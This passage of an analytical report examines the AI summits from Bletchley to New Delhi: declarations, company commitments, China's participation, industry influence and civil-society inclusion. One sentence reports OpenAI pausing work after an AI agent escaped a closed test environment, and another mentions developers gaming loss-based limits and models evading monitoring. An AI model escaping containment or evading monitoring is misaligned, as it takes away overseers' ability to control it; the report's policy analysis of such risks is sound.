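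Officials had expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February, but had still not released it by Saturday afternoon. India's IT minister had more than 70 signatories on Friday and hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The Indian government later said that it had waited a day to collect as many as possible. The unchanged draft supports this explanation, since the hosts were adding names and had no need to reopen the text.

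### Two promises from the companies

Thirteen AI developers made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists three more Indian participants, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

In the first promise, the companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and to publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. A labour ministry could use such data to see whether accountants, for example, are handing whole tasks to AI or only checking their work with it. Governments have few other ways to find this out, because the companies hold the records.

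The second promise is to strengthen testing in different languages and cultural settings, particularly those that existing tests neglect. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy. The promise has some bearing on safety as well as access, because a developer that tests a model only in English cannot know whether the model's safeguards work in Tamil or Hausa.

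Both promises are useful, but much milder than the Seoul pledge to stop developing a model whose risks remained intolerable. Neither could delay the release of a model. IAPS calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat, but concedes that the Seoul ones had limited practical effect. Outsiders can at least check fairly easily whether a company has published usage data, whereas the Seoul commitments left most of the important judgements to the companies.

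### Three shared projects

The declaration's three best-known initiatives were at different stages by the spring of 2026.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to what the declaration calls "foundational AI resources", such as computing power, datasets and models. CPPR counts 22 countries that endorsed it, while Singh and colleagues count 25 endorsers in total. The two figures agree if three of the endorsers were organisations. The Indian government published the charter among the summit's outcome documents, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists. At the end of April, Singh and colleagues still described it as a voluntary framework for promoting access. Because it is voluntary, it widens access only if governments or companies decide to share their resources.

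The Global AI Impact Commons had got further, and opened at the summit. It is an online library of AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits. Each entry uses a standard format to list the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. The entry on Adalat AI, for example, covers the conditions under which it would work in other common-law countries.

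Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped the working group that created the library, argue that it needs permanent staff and funding to keep the entries accurate. They also want it to include failures, which would make it more useful because a health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool learns as much from a hospital that abandoned one as from a hospital that was pleased with it. If developers contribute only their successes, the library could end up as advertising for their products.

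The Trusted AI Commons is a planned collection of tools for checking AI systems, including benchmarks, audit methods and ways of reducing bias. Countries can take whichever tools suit their own laws. India hosts a small secretariat, and a steering group is supposed to meet twice a year. CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the project by February. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

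This project was the slowest to start. DGA Group noted in February that it had not yet opened to the public. The OECD, Mozilla, the British AI Security Institute and others invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March, and still called the Commons "forthcoming". If it works, it could help governments that have no testing body of their own. CPPR gives the example of an official in Nigeria or Tanzania who has to decide whether an AI system is fair before buying it for a public service.

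### Why Washington and London endorsed this text

The two texts differ on nearly every point that had reportedly caused trouble in Paris:

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and sustainability | "Inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title, and ten more uses in the text | Neither word |
| United Nations | Cites UN resolutions; supports a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention |
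| Environment | Sustainable AI is a priority | Energy-efficient systems; AI's demands on "natural resources" |
| Market power | Aims to avoid "market concentration" | No mention |
| Global governance | A paragraph on coordinating it | The word "governance" does not appear; "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Earlier summits | Commends Bletchley and Seoul | No mention |

The New Delhi declaration clearly meets two of the three conditions that the Americans had reportedly set in Paris by leaving out existential risk and the United Nations. It comes close to meeting the third, on environmental impact, because it treats AI's energy use mainly as a matter of efficiency, which companies would support anyway to lower their electricity bills.

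Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, made clear that the policy was unchanged. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit. He argued that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He criticized the UN's dialogue on AI governance for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the progression from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' titles, but doubted that the changes were much more than cosmetic.

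Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. That can only partly explain it, because the Paris statement, which the United States did not sign, was not binding either. The decision also depended on the content of the New Delhi declaration and on what the Americans wanted from the week.

The American delegation had come to sell American AI. Kratsios argued that no country could build all of its AI technology alone, and that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. American companies would supply the infrastructure, he said: "They build it; it's yours." He announced new financing for poorer countries that import American AI, as well as volunteers to help them use it. Wider diffusion of AI would mean more customers for American exporters, so India's theme suited Washington much better than France's had.

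India's role as host also mattered. On the Friday, India and the United States signed a bilateral declaration in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI. Fortune saw this as a marked improvement in relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to endorse Modi's declaration that same week would have been inconsistent with the new partnership, particularly since the text required nothing of its signatories.

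The British decision is harder to reconcile with what ministers had said about Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not address global governance, on which Twycross had wanted more clarity. It mentions security, which may have helped, but only in general terms, and it says nothing about terrorists or criminals misusing AI.

Downing Street's other complaint in Paris had been about "opportunity", and the Indian text addressed that better. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) sets out to promote growth, jobs and better public services, all of which the declaration supports. Still, if a lack of clarity was enough to keep Britain out in Paris, it should have been enough in New Delhi. The best explanation for Britain's change of position is that the United States now endorsed the text, which strengthens the suspicion that the American position had weighed heavily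 in 2025. But Britain joined the Trusted AI Commons without the Americans, so it did not simply follow Washington this time either.

### An achievement or an empty text

Its defenders saw the number of endorsers as the achievement. Singh and colleagues call it by far the broadest support in the series, and proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation about technology. The list includes Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and Cuba. Few texts on any subject have the support of all six. Stuart Russell, who campaigns for stricter safety rules, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential", and that their existence mattered most. He wanted countries to build on them until they had binding laws.

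CPPR also sees merit in the loose structure, which let governments join the projects that interested them without first agreeing on a common set of rules. For example, 24 countries endorsed principles on retraining workers, and 20 countries and UNICEF joined an alliance on inclusion.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Her description of the promises is accurate, but her inference about industry is weaker, because China, Cuba and the EU endorsed the same text and do not usually defer to American technology companies. A simpler explanation is that the text contained nothing that any of them objected to.

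The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) supports that explanation. The Commission linked its endorsement to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios had rejected outright. Both could endorse the declaration because it takes no position on global AI governance. Even so, according to DGA Group, the EU reportedly withheld support from some specific initiatives because they duplicated UN work.

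The New Delhi declaration compares poorly with Bletchley's. At Bletchley, 28 countries accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, a claim some of them might have preferred to avoid. In New Delhi, more than three times as many countries agreed on much less, in the same week that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away". The wider support could still prove valuable if, as Russell hopes, a later host persuades the same governments to accept something more definite. The smaller projects did not depend on countries endorsing the declaration. Nigeria joined the Trusted AI Commons, according to CPPR, but is not on the list of countries that endorsed the declaration.

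## China's part in the summits

Britain invited China to Bletchley because it thought that rules for frontier AI would have to include every country able to build it. A model built outside the rules could be just as dangerous, and developers bound by them will be reluctant to slow down if their rivals do not have to. Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, his foreign secretary, argued that the government could not protect the British public from AI's risks if it left China out, The Independent reported. Several experts consulted by the Centre for the Governance of AI thought the chance to engage China might be fleeting, because China was likely to remain shut out of discussions at the OECD and the G7 and its AI policy might be easy to influence only for a while (GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit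 on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*).

### The dispute over the invitation

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She said that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit (City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*). The recent arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act helped her case.

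The Bletchley Declaration contained almost no commitments that a government could break, so the British risked little by letting China endorse it, provided they gave nothing valuable away in the discussions. In City AM's *UK minister*, Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said they would not, and distinguished talks on safety from AI innovations, which Britain "would not want to share with anybody but our allies".

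The allies themselves pressed Britain less openly. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes an underlying expectation that Britain would stay close to American policy on China, and the Biden administration had just tightened its export controls on AI chips. China had accepted the invitation, but two days before the summit it was still unclear whether it would send anyone.

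The compromise was to include China in only part of the event. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that "like-minded countries" would hold some sessions together and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. When the Guardian had reported in September that Sunak might bar China from half the summit, a Chinese security expert told the state-run Global Times that the "like-minded" were forming a "small circle" that excluded China.

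It is not quite clear how far China was excluded. The British list of participants in Sunak's session on Thursday, the second day, leaves China out, as do the official photographs. But on Friday China's science ministry announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*. Reuters took this to be the leaders' meeting, as did a University of Southampton commentary, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). The British would not comment on individual countries. China did not back the statement on testing that came out of Sunak's session, and its science ministry declined to say why.

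Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, later called the invitation politically difficult but correct. Sunak had succeeded in the limited aim of getting China to accept the words "catastrophic harm".

### Who came and what China endorsed

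| Summit | Head of the Chinese delegation | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on safety testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Not named in the published accounts | Neither text | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Paris, 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Paris statement | None |
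| New Delhi, 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | New Delhi declaration | None |

At the opening session at Bletchley, Wu called for tests graded by level of risk and said that AI must always remain under human control (RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023)). He also said that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported.

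All of this came almost word for word from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which Xi Jinping had launched on 18 October, two weeks earlier and a day after the new American chip controls. The initiative calls for cooperation against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, and for systems that people can review and trace. It also opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain, which is plainly a complaint about the chip controls. It calls for developing countries to have more say, and supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The delegation promoted the initiative throughout its visit, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

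The organisers of the Seoul summit again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS reports, so it had no part in the leaders' declaration. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session on 22 May, but China was not among the governments that agreed the resulting statement (MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024)). Brian Tse also spoke there. He heads Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and was one of ten academic and civil-society organisations at the summit.

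China's reasons for staying out of the ministers' statement at Seoul can only be inferred. It may have objected to the procedure, since the ministers undertook to carry out the themes of the leaders' declaration, and China had little reason to implement a text it had not been allowed to help write. Or it may have objected to the substance, since the ministers planned joint guidelines for testing, and China had not backed the statement on testing at Bletchley. The procedural explanation seems slightly more likely, because the Chinese company Zhipu had accepted more demanding promises on thresholds a day earlier and is unlikely to have done so against its government's wishes. But Zhipu had kept the right to judge its own models, and common guidelines might have reduced that freedom.

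China sent a much more senior official to Paris. Zhang belonged to the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, and came as Xi's "special representative". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes this as a significant step up from the vice minister at Bletchley. The difference may be partly because the British and the Koreans had invited China only at ministerial level. Zhang spoke about combining development with security and also referred to the 2023 initiative.

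A year later China went back to sending a vice minister. Chen addressed the New Delhi plenary on 19 February 2026, where he presented Xi's initiative again and described China's progress in AI (Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026)). He attended partly because relations between China and India had improved. India's consul general in Shanghai linked China's participation to Modi's visit to China the previous August, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*. But the summit fell during Chinese New Year, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

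### Companies and institutes

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, do not seem to have published their safety frameworks on time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews Chinese voluntary initiatives up to late 2025 and mentions no framework from any of the three.

The most detailed Chinese framework in that review came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute that had made no commitments at Seoul. The laboratory published it with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a model for other developers. The framework has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer approaching one should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line", for example by making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents, can lead to restrictions on further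 development or release. DeepSeek, which is not a Seoul signatory either, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyber attacks, but did not disclose the results.

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms endorsed domestic safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. The firms included all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei. They promised to fund safety teams, have people try to break their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and allow outside oversight. Concordia AI notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds.

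The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, followed up on the domestic pledge. It asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets, and encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. In July 2025 the alliance's pledge was widened to cover misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

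The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, also debuted in Paris, at a side event. It is a network rather than a single testing body, and its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s, and includes in that history the senior Chinese experts who attended Bletchley. So the British invitation may have had some effect inside China, though the network would perhaps have formed anyway.

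CnAISDA gave foreign institutes a contact in China, but it was unclear whom it represented. It said it had government backing, but no official had publicly confirmed this by the spring of 2025. Concordia AI questioned whether it had a domestic mandate or could test models.

### China's own forums

The 2023 initiative was a list of principles with no organisation behind it. China began to add practical offers in September 2024, when it presented a project at the UN to build AI skills and capacity in poorer countries (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*). In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That July the premier, Li Qiang, told the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, that the world urgently needed a consensus on balancing AI's development against its risks. Donald Trump had published a plan to cut AI regulation days earlier (Dawn's *China urges global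 consensus on balancing AI development, security*, 2025).

The organisation formally launched at the same conference in July 2026. Its stated aim is to give developing countries a stronger voice, and the launch came with 5,000 training places for them, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing. Xi attended the conference for the first time and gave the keynote speech to an audience that included other heads of state and government (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He called for openness and opposed one country dominating AI (SCMP, *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI*, 2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, from Stanford, calls the conference a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

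By late 2026, China had its own organisation, which, like the New Delhi summit, was mainly meant to spread AI to countries that lack it. A government that wants training or cheap models can take part in both. The organisation is less of a rival to what the British set up at Bletchley, because offering training does not replace testing frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* nevertheless expected it to displace CnAISDA as China's main international vehicle for AI safety.

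China still describes the UN as the proper centre for AI governance, partly because every state belongs to it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report co-led by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also argues for a framework centred on the UN. But the report was written for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, and its criticism of export controls as a "zero-sum game mindset" is close to the Chinese government's.

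### A platform or a shared concern

One reading of this record is that China uses the summits to be heard while it builds a forum it can lead. The speeches fit this reading well, since Wu, Zhang and Chen all promoted the same Chinese initiative at summits with very different themes. So does the choice of speakers in 2026, when a vice minister went to New Delhi in February and the president spoke in Shanghai in July.

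On the other reading, China takes part because it shares the concern about severe risks. The best evidence is in documents written for Chinese officials and companies, since China has less reason to write these to impress foreign diplomats. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government standards committee covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control in its AI safety framework, and in 2025 it added preventing loss of control as a principle. In September 2026 the AI regulator flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

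Concern about frontier risks has not yet shaped most of the requirements on Chinese developers. *Frontier Safety Policies* finds that the regulations mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. CAICT itself has observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

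China's concern about severe risks seems real, but its desire to be heard better explains its behaviour at the summits. Of the three government texts that dealt directly with testing frontier models or with their severe risks, China endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration. It endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, which barely mentioned those risks, and sent its most senior delegate to Paris. A government that worries about severe risks can still prefer a forum that includes it more fully. The comparison is not entirely fair to China, because the hosts had restricted its role at the meetings that produced the two safety texts it did not endorse.

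China can also discuss AI with other governments outside the summits. China and the United States launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and further talks were under discussion after Xi and Trump met that autumn. China has also held a dialogue with Britain, attended by officials from several ministries on each side (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*). The head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department led the Chinese delegation.

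## AI companies as participants and agenda-shapers

Only governments and international organisations endorsed the summit declarations, but companies took part in all four summits. A company can do at least four different things at a summit, so its presence is weak evidence of influence, although critics often treat it as proof.

### Four roles

| Role | What the company does | What would show it |
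|---|---|---|
| Expert witness | Gives officials information about AI that they could not easily get themselves | Officials asked for the information, outsiders can check it, and some of it is inconvenient for the company |
| Party making a promise | Publicly undertakes to do something | A published text with the company's name under it |
| Investor | Announces spending | A sum, a recipient and a period, with no earlier announcement of the same money |
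| Lobbyist | Tries to change what the summit discusses or agrees | Letters, meeting records or drafts showing what the company asked for, followed by a change in that direction |

Lobbying is the hardest of these to document because most of it happens in private, and the final text doesn't show when a company has kept a subject off the agenda.

A company can also play several roles in one week. In New Delhi, Anthropic joined the developers' voluntary commitments and announced a new office in Bengaluru, and its head, Dario Amodei, addressed the summit. A minister pleased about the office may ask for less in the commitments.

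### Bletchley Park

Matt Clifford planned to divide about 100 places roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The final guest list had 40 "industry and related organisations", half of them headquartered in the United States. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) identified 34 of the 40 as technology companies; the rest included trade bodies. The Irish News (2023) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and Sony planned to send executives. The UK Government also listed critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

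Companies attended the Bletchley summit largely to provide expertise. On the first day they joined governments, academics and civil-society groups at roundtables, whose conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Before the summit, officials had also asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The published answers were useful because anyone could read and compare them.

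The first of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as a company's models become more capable. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which it describes as the first policy of its kind. By late October the British government was asking Anthropic's competitors for a framework with nearly the same name, and seven months later sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. Anthropic may have lobbied for this, or officials may have liked the idea. Either way, it is one of the clearest cases of a company's idea reaching the summit agenda, and it meant more work for developers.

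Sunak's interview with Elon Musk attracted more attention but is weaker evidence of influence. The two men talked on the Thursday evening, after the summit had closed and a day after governments had agreed the declaration, so the interview came too late to change the text. It did show how highly the prime minister regarded Musk. The arrangement was odd because Musk's company xAI was one of the developers whose models the new British institute might have to test.

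### The chief executives and the money

The Paris summit had a business day at Station F. CSIS found that leaders preferred to talk about speeding up AI, while discussions of losing control of it took place at side events. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, a critical account of the week that Müller and Spielkamp wrote for their advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, mentions "billion-dollar promises" and Big Tech parties in its introduction. It also credits the summit with making the sustainability of AI itself an international political issue.

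The New Delhi summit included a round table for chief executives, and company heads also gave speeches. Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". His concern about dependence is serious, and it is also a good selling point for Mistral, a European company competing with American suppliers. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would think the summit was about Silicon Valley's impact in India.

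India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over the next two years. Singh and colleagues use the same figure but call it "investment announcements", which is safer. Fortune lists the largest ones:

| Investor | Sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | AI and data infrastructure in India |
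| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | Data centres powered by renewable energy |
| Microsoft | $50 billion | By 2030 | The whole Global South |
| A group led by Blackstone | $600 million | Not given | Shares in Neysa, an Indian cloud start-up |
| Google | $60 million | Not given | Two funds, for AI in government and in science |

Microsoft's figure is the clearest example of money that was not all new. The company said it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion, building on the $17.5 billion it had committed to India in 2025. If the $50 billion includes that commitment, at most $32.5 billion was new, to be shared between India and the rest of the Global South.

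The Reliance and Adani pledges appear to be new, based on Fortune's account, but they extend beyond the minister's two-year period. The pledges total $210 billion. If both companies spent at an even rate, they would invest a little over $50 billion combined in those two years. The minister may have counted a decade of spending as if it were about to happen. Otherwise, he was expecting a great deal of money from other investors.

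Macron's Paris total of nearly €110 billion doesn't show how much investors would have spent in France anyway. The European Commission unveiled a €200 billion programme called InvestAI at around the same time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*. Adding the two figures together could count some projects twice.

The biggest investors were mostly conglomerates, investment firms and a Gulf state, which profit from building data centres regardless of whose models run in them. Few were frontier developers. In New Delhi, OpenAI took part in such a deal as a customer, the first for the data-centre business of the Indian company TCS.

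### The argument that companies captured the summits

Regulatory capture is what happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Applied to the summits, the argument has three premises:

1. Companies had access that other groups lacked.
2. The agenda changed in the companies' favour.
3. Their access caused the change.

AI companies generally had better access to the summits than civil-society groups, which were usually present. The heads of three leading developers met Sunak in May 2023, before he had announced any summit. On the second day at Bletchley, the developers joined a small group of governments in a session that most other guests did not attend, and in New Delhi chief executives had their own round table. This access did not give the companies formal control. The statement from the Bletchley session, as published by the UK government, left "the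 overall framework for AI", including standard-setting, to governments.

The second premise is less clear, because critics mean opposite things by it. Some think the early focus on catastrophe benefited the leading developers, since strict safety rules would burden smaller rivals. The French AI commission and JD Vance suspected this. Others think the same developers benefited when the summits later lost that focus, because they avoided the rules. Each claim may be true of some companies, but someone who believes both about the same companies would treat any agenda as evidence of capture.

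Decent evidence supports the second version. The companies' promises in New Delhi were milder than those in Seoul, and the New Delhi declaration dropped the Paris statement's aim of avoiding market concentration. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people had discussed risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not make it into the official outcome.

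Singh and colleagues see the same change differently. They argue that India, by putting poorer countries' needs first, showed that frontier developers need not define the global conversation about AI. A summit can reduce both developers' obligations and their control over what it discusses.

Nor did all the leading developers want less attention to risk. After Paris, Anthropic asked for three subjects to be at the top of the next agenda:

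- keeping democracies ahead in AI, including through control of the chip supply chain;
- security risks, such as biological weapons and systems acting autonomously;
- the effects on jobs and the economy.

Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure the dangers. These requests also served Anthropic's interests, since chip controls hurt Chinese competitors and a transparency rule is easier to follow for a company that already publishes its plan. But the rule would have bound Anthropic too, and the company was asking for more oversight than the French organisers had provided.

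The New Delhi summit delivered very little of what Anthropic had wanted. The closest match was the promise to publish data on how people use AI. Anthropic had begun publishing such data during the week of the Paris summit in its Economic Index, which tracks the economic activities for which people use its models, so this promise would require less of it than new promises on other subjects. The match is some evidence of Anthropic's influence, though labour ministries had their own reasons to want the data.

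The third premise is the weakest. In the best-documented case of a decision following access, developers met Sunak in 2023 and he announced a safety summit within weeks. That decision favoured safety, so it does not help explain why Paris and New Delhi moved away from it. France had a national developer to protect, but Mistral's interests matched the government's own wish for a European AI industry, and a government can favour a local company without taking orders from it. DGA Group did not say who had pressured the negotiators in New Delhi.

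Capture in the strong sense is therefore unproven. A milder explanation fits the record better, at least for the two later summits. The hosts wanted investment and wider use of AI, and the companies wanted customers. A government in that position may avoid awkward subjects without being asked.

### Looking for coordination elsewhere

By late 2026 some leading developers were asking for much firmer limits than the recent summits had discussed, and the next summit was not due until June 2027. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies with employee-level access, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination between the United States and China while American export controls stayed in place.

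OpenAI wanted common measurements and incident reports, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed that the United States lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case for shared standards to the UN Security Council that month.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. This resembles the procedure companies accepted at Seoul, except that all developers would share the same limits.

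As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is about 2.08. At one in six, they fall to 6 and about 1.79, so lower numbers mean better prediction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the testing organisation METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone. Much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing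 power would not capture.

OpenAI published its own scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. It also disclosed that it had temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a closed test environment. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty.

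Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He had three objections to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out with his figures.

His first objection is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

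Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

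These objections are strong against using loss as the only measure, but Pachocki had proposed using it with others. The harder disagreement is over who should apply the limits. In September, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to favor limits on the pace of development, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

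In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly answers this by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. A law would take the final decision away from the companies, but an American law would not bind developers in China, so Amodei still needs the two governments to reach an agreement.

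## Who is represented: civil society, academics, workers and developing countries

Campaigners, academics and ministers from developing countries attended the summits alongside companies. A host can cite their attendance as proof that its summit was inclusive, but a campaigner with a badge for the exhibition hall is much less included than a government whose officials delete a sentence from the draft.

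Inclusion has three degrees. A group is present if it gets into the summit and can talk to the people there. It is heard if it takes part in the sessions where leaders, ministers or their negotiators deal with the subject it cares about. It changes the text if governments endorse different wording because of it. Changing the text is the hardest of the three to prove. The best evidence would be an early draft, a record of what the group asked for, and a final version closer to that request.

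A group may speak from the main stage and still have no chance of changing the summit text. In both Paris and New Delhi, officials had nearly settled the wording before the summit opened, so anyone who wanted to change it had to reach the sherpas or the working groups earlier.

### The open letter and the Bletchley guest list

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The organisers were the Open Rights Group, the Trades Union Congress (TUC, the British union federation) and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and union federations representing tens of millions of workers.

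The letter called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". It gave examples of harm already happening, such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender profiling an applicant by postcode. The signatories wanted these communities to have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

The UK Government's guest list largely supports the complaint about workers. It includes 46 academic and civil-society bodies, at least 17 of them universities or university departments, but no trade union. Civil society was better represented. The guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work on present harms, and the Alignment Research Center and the Future of Life Institute, which worry more about frontier AI. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute were also guests, and both signed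 the letter. The letter described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", which is more accurate than saying it was excluded.

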